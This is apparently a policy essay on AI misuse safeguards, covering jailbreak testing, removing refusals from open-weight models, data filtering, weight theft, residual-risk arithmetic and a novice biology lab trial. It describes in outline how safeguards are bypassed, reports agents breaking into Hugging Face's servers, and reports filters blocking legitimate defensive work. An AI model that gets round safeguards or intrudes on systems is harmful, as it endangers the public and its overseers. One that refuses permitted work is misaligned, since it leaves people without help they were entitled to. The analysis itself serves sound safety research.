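An expert broke the safeguards on the second model in AISI's comparison after seven hours, but they were still much harder to break than the earlier model's. For a release decision, how hard a safeguard is to break usually matters more than whether it can be broken. If only breakability counted, a model that anyone could jailbreak in 10 minutes would deserve the same credit as one that took weeks of specialist work to jailbreak and exposed most attackers to a ban.

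According to AISI, making safeguards harder to break can also delay cheap, widespread misuse while defenders prepare. Safeguards on today's leading models cannot keep a capability from malicious users forever, because developing a model with that capability becomes cheaper over time. The delay will be shorter if another developer sells a similar model with weak safeguards, because attackers can switch to that model.

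A 40-fold increase from 10 minutes is still only about seven hours, or one working day for an expert. That would hardly stop a criminal group that can hire one. The delay is a more serious obstacle for a novice who has to find a jailbreak alone, keep an account open and get dozens of useful answers before the developer fixes the flaw. The evidence therefore supports trusting safeguards more to stop novices seeking biological weapons than to stop skilled hackers, particularly since AISI's cyber jailbreaks seemed to preserve the model's abilities.

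## Do safeguards count if someone else can get the weights?

AISI and the other testers attacked each model through its developer's own service, where the developer could filter every request. Anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them, can run the model on private or rented computers without those filters. Safeguards that justified selling access may therefore do little to limit what people do with a copy of the model.

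### Safeguards on someone else's hardware

Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights comes without them. Identity checks, bans and reviews of past records also stop working, because the developer can't see who is using the copy or for what. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to repair safeguards or withdraw the model. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Companies that host an open-weight model for customers can add their own filters, but an attacker can choose a host without any.

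Refusal training changes the weights, so a copy still refuses dangerous requests at first. But anyone who has the weights can change them again. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss, a model the company was about to publish. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but this training largely preserved gpt-oss's ability on general tests such as GPQA.

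Most attackers would not have to do the training themselves, because a novice can download a modified model that an expert made. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 results for "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed a model's refusals. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The number of results does not show how well these versions work.

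A good score on a jailbreak test is weak evidence that an open-weight model's safeguards will prevent misuse. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted jailbreaks. In its report, published by the US standards agency NIST, CAISI warns that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards whatever the test result.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

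Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In 2025, OpenAI instead modified gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models, as an attacker might, and tested the modified model.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, specialist training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. It compared both with o3, a closed model it had judged below its High threshold in both subjects. It also compared the biology version with other developers' open-weight models.

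The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to browse the web better. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It answered long written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the biology version did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access. The paper's summary that the trained model underperformed o3 therefore fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

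Training for hacking helped much less. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so removing refusals did not help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and misusing tools. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack in the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system, but might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws.

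OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version had reached the High threshold. This inability argument also covered what an attacker could add to the model. It did not count refusal training as a safeguard, which is the right standard for a model that anyone can retrain.

The test may still have underestimated a capable attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Better techniques may also appear later. If an attacker then gets High-level help from gpt-oss, OpenAI cannot add a classifier to the copies people already have. A developer planning an open release therefore needs a wider gap between its test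 results and the threshold than a developer that can change its safeguards later.

OpenAI also considered what the release would add to the open-weight models already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of small improvements could bring open models past the High threshold even if no single release seemed to matter.

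### GLM-5.2 and the value of refusals

In 2026, SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

A refusal rate of zero makes little difference to a determined attacker, who could have downloaded a version that doesn't refuse. It matters more for people who would give up after a refusal or who use the model through an ordinary website. Safeguards also hardly impeded AISI when it tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

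Other tests show that GLM-5.2 still had important weaknesses as a hacking tool. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places its overall cyber ability in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved none of Irregular's open-ended research challenges or long attack scenarios, although it often completed an early stage of the scenarios. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would therefore still have needed considerable skill to finish a complex attack. The same lack of refusals would be much more dangerous in an open model that could complete such attacks alone.

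### Removing dangerous material from training data

Filtering the training data could still protect a model after its weights become public, because removing refusals does not restore knowledge that the model never learned. The evidence on whether filtering works is mixed.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, claims that filtering training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried a version of this by removing cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these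 measures.

Moonshot's measures raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five and outperformed its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the result. The comparison also doesn't show whether an attacker could restore the lost ability with further training. Cyber skills may be especially hard to filter out because finding flaws to attack requires much of the same knowledge as finding flaws to repair.

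OpenAI's results with biology were less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut several broader biology datasets by about half. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did about as well on general tests but was trained without that cut. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology once both models had stopped refusing to answer. Wallace and colleagues found no such difference.

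They concluded that the reduction had produced no easy safety gain. They also saw a possible benefit, since an attacker might gain little by training the model on more biology. But the comparison tested a cut in ordinary biology data, so it does not show what happens when a developer removes nearly all the dangerous details. The models may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect.

Giving the model a web browser can weaken the protection further because the model can look up what it never learned. Filtering is therefore likely to work best for knowledge that is hard to find online and hard for an attacker to collect for further training. Before counting filtering as a safeguard, a developer should remove the model's refusals, try to restore the missing ability, and then test the model with a browser.

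### Why developers publish weights anyway

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They acknowledged the models carry real risks but argued that defenders need tools as capable as those attackers use. They also said open models increase transparency and help people find and fix flaws. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

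Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The safeguards on advanced closed models misidentified some of the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

Some of these benefits are hard to provide through vetted access. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. For example, when the US government's order in June 2026 cut defenders off from Mythos 5 overnight, an organisation with its own copy of a model could have kept working.

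Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories benefit when open ones spread. The argument that open models help defenders is fairly strong for cybersecurity, because someone who wants to repair a flaw can use the same model to find it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because hospitals and vaccine makers have much less use for the help an attacker would want.

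Some developers of open models have begun to treat release as a security decision. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. The delay gave Z.ai's partners a short head start, but the company could no longer control who used the model once it had published the weights.

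### Protecting the weights from theft

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to stop people from stealing them. The AI company Magic says in its policy that the effectiveness of measures such as refusals and monitoring is "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include security measures for weights.

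RAND, a US research organisation, ranks the security of weights on a five-level scale according to the attackers it should stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **Level 3:** organised criminals and malicious insiders.
- **Level 4:** the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- **Level 5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

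Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy uses security levels in line with RAND's. It recommends level 2 for the company's first thresholds in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, though it says the whole field would have to adopt level 4. On RAND's scale, level 2 would not be enough against organised crime, malicious insiders or targeted state attacks. The company's actual security may exceed the recommendation, but a safety case based on the policy alone could not rely on that.

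Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered a broader group of attackers. Version 2.2 of its policy, which applied to Claude Opus 4, required a model's weights to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The standard also covered state-sponsored hackers who used broad, untargeted techniques. By implication, it did not promise protection against a state that singled out Anthropic and developed a new method of attack.

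Excluding the most capable states can be reasonable if the main danger is that a model helps novices. A state with its own weapons programme may gain little from that help. But it might pass on the stolen weights or lose control of them, and novices could then use the model without safeguards. The exclusion is also harder to defend for a model that speeds up expert hackers, because a state may benefit most from stealing it.

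OpenAI organises its High security requirements by practice rather than by type of attacker. The requirements cover threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development and supply chains, daily operations, and auditing and transparency. These practices should all make theft harder, but outsiders can't tell from the list which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

Independent verification would help, and Anthropic's standard did require plans for audits. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat analysis, a review of whether a sample of its controls worked, and tests by recognised experts. It had to share the findings with its management, but the audit criterion did not require it to publish them. AISI's jailbreak tests give the public some outside evidence about filters, but an audit that only management sees gives the public no comparable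 evidence about protection against theft.

### A minimum level of risk

The chance of theft limits how much even perfect filters can reduce risk. Let *q* be the probability that someone steals the weights during a year, and *H* the expected extra harm that year if they do. *H* includes harm by the thief and by anyone else who gets the unguarded copy. Let *S* be the expected extra harm in a year without theft, when everyone has to use the guarded service. The residual risk is then:

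R = q · H + (1 − q) · S

Better filters reduce *S*, but they cannot reduce it below zero. The residual risk is therefore at least *qH*.

In the invented example of 20 attackers a year, the unguarded model added 0.56 expected successful attacks a year and the guarded one added 0.09. Suppose a thief publishes the weights at the start of the year and all 20 attackers use them, so *H* is 0.56. The table compares the original filters with filters that leave a tenth as much risk.

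| Probability of theft | Minimum risk, with perfect filters | Risk with original filters | Risk with filters ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.028 | 0.114 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 0.112 | 0.184 | 0.119 |
| 100% | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.560 |

If theft is impossible, the better filters cut the risk by 90%. If the probability of theft is 20%, the filters cut the risk by only about 35%, because most of the remaining risk comes from theft. The last row also describes an open release, since publishing the weights gives everyone an unguarded copy with certainty.

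Suppose the developer has promised to keep the added risk below 0.05 successful attacks a year. With a 20% chance of theft, no filter could keep the risk below that limit. The developer would first have to reduce the chance of theft below about 9% or make the model less capable. If its risk estimate counts the filters but leaves out theft, the developer could therefore approve a release whose risk exceeds its own limit.

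Neither *q* nor *H* is easy to estimate. The example assumes that the thief publishes the weights, which is close to the worst case for misuse by novices. A spy agency that kept them secret might cause much less harm of this kind. The probability of theft also grows over time, so a 5% chance each year becomes about 14% over three years, and a copy stolen in the first year is still available in the third. But a stolen copy becomes less valuable once equally capable models are free to download.

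### Are safeguards only a delay?

Safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability from attackers only until an open model offers the same help. In 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open models it tested were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

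CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Measures of general ability also show a short gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, advocates for open models.

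The newest estimate is shorter still. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. No open model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Closed developers may have reached the same level earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer.

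A model can be slightly behind in general ability but much further behind in dangerous skills. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release. But AISI and CAISI found in tests that it was much worse at hacking than leading American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, compared with their average of 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. AISI also warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

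Many people also cannot run the strongest open models themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The hardware is a real obstacle for a novice working alone, but a criminal group can rent it or use a hosting service without strict filters. Running an attack can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models.

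Even so, a delay prevents some harm. In the invented example, safeguards on the closed model prevent 0.47 expected successes in a full year. If an equally capable unguarded model appears after four months, they prevent about 0.16 in that year, and if it appears after seven months, about 0.27. These figures assume that attackers make steady progress and don't postpone their attempts. If they all wait for the open model, the safeguards may only delay the attacks.

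The delay is much more valuable if defenders use it to prepare. If a software company finds a flaw with a closed model and its customers install the patch, an attacker who finds the same flaw with an open model six months later can't use it against them. Customers who haven't installed the patch are still exposed, so the value of the delay depends on how quickly customers install patches.

The delay also starts again with each more capable closed model, so attackers who rely on open models may always be several months behind, even though they eventually get every particular ability. This gap will shrink if open models keep improving faster. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, a 4.4-month gap would close in about 11 months. This forecast is very uncertain because a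 small change in either rate would move the date considerably, and open developers may follow Moonshot in holding back dangerous skills.

A few months' delay probably helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can repair software in days, but new vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring can take years to put in place. AISI's estimates also cover only cyber abilities, so they do not show how long a delay in biology would last. A developer that justifies a release by the delay its safeguards provide should therefore say which defences will be ready before an open model catches up.

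## Can one successful jailbreak do permanent harm?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its classifiers within days, but it cannot take back the dangerous answers that users have already received and may have saved, shared or published. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, but a thief has to break in to get them, while a jailbreaker can get an answer through the ordinary service. Critics of safeguards therefore argue that a filter in front of a dangerous model has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success.

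Nobody can take back an answer once a model has given it. But the argument that one jailbreak can do permanent harm also requires someone to get past the safeguards and learn enough to cause serious harm.

### Information that nobody can recall

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be hazardous. An attacker has to search many possible ways of doing harm for one that works. A chatbot's answer can shorten that search by picking out the facts that matter, so it can be dangerous even if every fact in it is on the internet.

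The harm done by information that can't be taken back depends on what else an attacker needs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A single insight would be enough to destroy a city, and governments could not keep it secret for long. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although the knowledge of how to make them is just as permanent.

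A dispute about horsepox, a relative of smallpox, raised the same issue. Scientists had bought DNA fragments from a company, assembled the virus from them, and published their methods. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warned that one well-meaning scientist can release such information irretrievably. He acknowledged that specialists already knew such a virus could be assembled, but news coverage had explained it to the public. One of his main proposals was to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, because most groups that can assemble DNA cannot make the building blocks themselves. About 20% of the market was unscreened at the time. Screening could stop many people from using the method even though it was already public.

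### The arithmetic of many tries

If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three million give a 95% chance. A safeguard that almost never fails is therefore still likely to fail at some point if enough people test it.

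Tests before release can easily miss such a rare failure. A test of 1,000 attempts has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that happens once in a million attempts. If none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

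Jones and colleagues also replace the single success rate with a separate probability for each query:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

One study found that many queries have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. Someone who keeps repeating such a query may eventually get an answer. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict those in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but the forecasts are still more useful than assuming that a test without failures means no risk. The experiments used models from 2024 and attackers who did not learn from their failures.

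Real attackers learn, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose an attacker who finds a working trick can use it 100 times before the developer fixes it. If the average is still one success per million attempts, the chance that anyone gets through in a million attempts is only about 1%, but whoever does gets 100 answers. For an attack that needs 30 answers, this is more dangerous than a million independent attempts, which would produce only one answer on average. The developer also learns from failed attempts and can ban the people who make them, which lowers the success rate of later attempts.

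The 63% figure also includes jailbreaks that give an attacker little or no help. Many jailbroken answers are incomplete, wrong or no better than what a search engine provides. If only one successful answer in 20 gives real uplift, the chance that a million independent attempts produce such an answer falls from 63% to about 5%. A developer therefore needs to estimate how often a jailbreak yields something useful, and how many useful answers the same person can collect.

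### When is one answer enough?

Many dangerous projects require several pieces of information, which *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, rather than a fact or an experimental result. An attacker may also lack money, time or equipment, and information can only partly make up for that.

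An answer that explains one step of a laboratory procedure can therefore be useless to a novice, who still has to carry out all the others, but decisive for a skilled team that has mastered every other step. Lewis and colleagues add that information can become more hazardous over time, for example when a technique it relies on becomes much cheaper. Someone could save an answer that is useless today and use it years later, after the developer has fixed the jailbreak.

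A developer has time to interrupt an attacker who needs help for weeks, but an attacker who needs a single session can finish before the developer notices. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. If such a developer has a one-in-five chance each week of cutting an attacker off, someone who needs ten weeks of help has about an 11% chance of getting all of it.

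An attacker with a universal jailbreak might try to get ahead of a ban or a fix by asking every question on the first day and saving the answers. That could work for a written plan, and Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its protection was weaker against someone who needs only one short session. It works less well for troubleshooting, because the attacker can't ask why an experiment failed until it has. But a ban or a fix doesn't erase the attacker's progress, and they may be able to continue with another model. Cutting them off is therefore most useful when the remaining help is hard to get elsewhere.

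### A laboratory trial with novices

A brief failure of the safeguards would be very dangerous if novices could complete difficult laboratory work after a few good answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much novices achieve with far more help than a few answers. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

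Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used a stand-in virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

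The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models either reduced or increased success.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the group with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

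Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over the trial. Since those prompts did so little to help novices finish the core tasks, one leaked answer from the same models would probably have helped even less. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

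These results also suggest that written plans are a poor substitute for laboratory tests. Participants in Anthropic's trials wrote much better plans with an unguarded model, but a novice may still be unable to carry them out.

#### What the trial cannot show

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions were far too high, which is a reason to be wary of risk models that rely on expert guesses for the same quantities.

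The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. It ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. A later model that gives correct sequences would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

Better-trained users might also have got more out of the same models. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The trial does not show what an experienced biologist could do if given the one piece of information they lacked.

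In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of this without attracting attention, but might have much longer than eight weeks.

### Why cyberattacks are different

In cybersecurity, one answer from a model can give an attacker everything they need. Lewis and colleagues note that a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software, while even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state. If a model finds an unknown flaw and writes a working attack, banning the user an hour later does not stop the attack.

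But the attacker's saved answer stops working against customers once they install a patch, and it loses value as other tools become able to find the same flaw, as with Log4Shell. The AI developer can also help by sharing its record of the leaked answer with the software's maker, who can then see exactly what to fix. In biology, a similar record would show what an attacker had learned, but it would not provide a vaccine.

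A flaw in widely used software can cause permanent harm even if it is later fixed. Fixing it does not recover stolen data or undo damage to a hospital's systems. If only the attacker knows about the flaw, the fix may come years too late.

Some weaknesses in biological security can also be fixed quickly. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, discusses flaws in the tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA and argues that publishing such a flaw before a patch is available would be worrying. A company can fix its screening software with an update, but nobody can change people's immune systems that quickly. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability of this kind closes when protection becomes affordable and stays open if no protection is possible.

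Biological risks are also harder to measure. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology typically requires slow and expensive laboratory experiments. A developer may therefore not know which answer would supply the missing piece. Lewis and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

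### Which harms call for near-perfect prevention?

A developer needs to prevent nearly every jailbreak if a single answer could complete an attack and defenders could not limit the damage in time. If an attacker would need sustained help, or defenders could quickly make the answer useless, the developer can accept some successful jailbreaks as long as it detects and fixes them fast enough.

| Kind of help | Could one answer be enough? | Can defenders respond in time? | What safeguards must do |
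|---|---|---|---|
| Months of laboratory guidance for a novice | Unlikely, on the evidence from mid-2025 models | Yes, by ending access while the work continues | Detect misuse and repair jailbreaks quickly |
| The last missing piece for a skilled biological weapons team | Yes | Probably not | Prevent nearly every success |
| An attack on a flaw that already has a patch | Yes | Yes, if customers have installed it | Detect misuse and speed up patching |
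| An attack on an unknown flaw in critical software | Yes | Often not before the first attack | Prevent nearly every success, and report any leak to the software's maker |

Filters alone are unlikely to provide near-perfect prevention for a public product. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over a million independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million test attempts with no successes, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

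The developer can instead reduce the number of attempts. If vetted users make only 2,000 relevant requests a year, a success rate of one in 200,000 would meet the same 1% limit, and about 600,000 test attempts without a successful jailbreak would be enough to show it. The developer could also try to remove the dangerous ability from the model, or block the whole subject for ordinary users so that a classifier does not have to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic blocks most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5, according to The Irish Times.

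Such strict prevention can cause harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin, because they knew of no antitoxin for it. As a result, fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later studied the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Bostrom likewise thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. A developer that demands near-perfect prevention for a whole subject should therefore be able to name the kind of answer that would complete an attack.

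## Are findings about raw capability the only ones that can be relied on?

A developer that cannot prevent every dangerous answer could give safeguards no credit at all, and release a model only if tests show that it lacks the dangerous ability. The argument for this policy runs as follows:

1. Attackers can bypass a model's safeguards, or remove them if they get the weights.
2. A developer cannot test every method of attack before release.
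3. The users of a public model include determined adversaries.
4. Some of the harm they could do is irreversible.
5. Therefore, only a finding that the model lacks the dangerous ability can support a public release.

The premises are largely true. Davies' team at AISI broke every system it tested, anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, and nobody can take back a leaked answer. As for adversaries, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. But it is doubtful that the conclusion follows from these premises.

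### Who holds this view?

Few published authors, if any, hold the strict form of this argument. The blogger thezvi comes closest. In 2025 he wrote about OpenAI's planned protections against biological misuse, saying that "no one knows how to make such defenses robust" and that he expected them to provide little more than a delay. He thought the protections would probably fail if the public had extended access to a model well above the High threshold. He had hoped OpenAI would realise that its plan to rely on safeguards did not work.

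But thezvi conceded that one can't really object to a release if the developer shows that the model, as deployed, cannot cause severe harm. He doubts that developers can show this unless the model's capabilities only barely crossed the danger threshold. His doubt is about the evidence developers can produce, so better evidence could change it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no filter with realistic computing power can tell from harmless ones. It also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable. Ball concludes that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals".

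The proof shows that such models exist, but not whether any commercial model is one of them. It also applies only to filters, not to identity checks or account bans. Ball's conclusion implies that developers should build good judgement into the model itself. That would be another safeguard, so the conclusion doesn't support relying on capability tests.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had earlier made a milder version of this argument. It warned that if models could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, keeping the risks low "could be challenging", partly because of jailbreaks. US officials came close to the strict version in practice when they reportedly demanded safeguards for Fable 5 that no one could bypass.

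Some critics of AI companies reject the argument altogether. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, considers misuse through a developer's own service a relatively small problem. He thinks developers largely know how to prevent it, and could stop offering their models widely if it became serious. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly predicts that small-scale misuse will come to light before large-scale misuse, in time for the developer to withdraw the model. This is a good reply where harm builds up gradually, but it fails if the first serious misuse anyone notices is already a catastrophe.

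### Does an untested attack make the risk high?

Bowen and colleagues write that tests of a guarded model give "only a lower bound" on the harm an adversary might cause, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. How far the true harm might exceed that bound depends on how likely someone is to find a new attack, how many people use it and how soon the developer stops them.

Untested attacks can matter. Bowen and colleagues mention services that let customers train a closed model further on their own data. The developer usually screens the data, but researchers have easily got past such screening and restored unsafe behaviour. A developer that had tested only the chat service would not know about this weakness. It could respond by testing the training service too, or by closing it to the public, without giving up on safeguards.

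The premises imply that safeguards can't guarantee safety. The conclusion follows only if release requires a guarantee, or if capability tests don't have the same weakness. But developers don't require a guarantee for other risks, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 strongly suggests that capability tests do have the same weakness.

### How reliable are capability tests?

A capability test can miss an ability because the testers did not draw it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it includes an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It cites Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task without tools but succeed with a better set-up.

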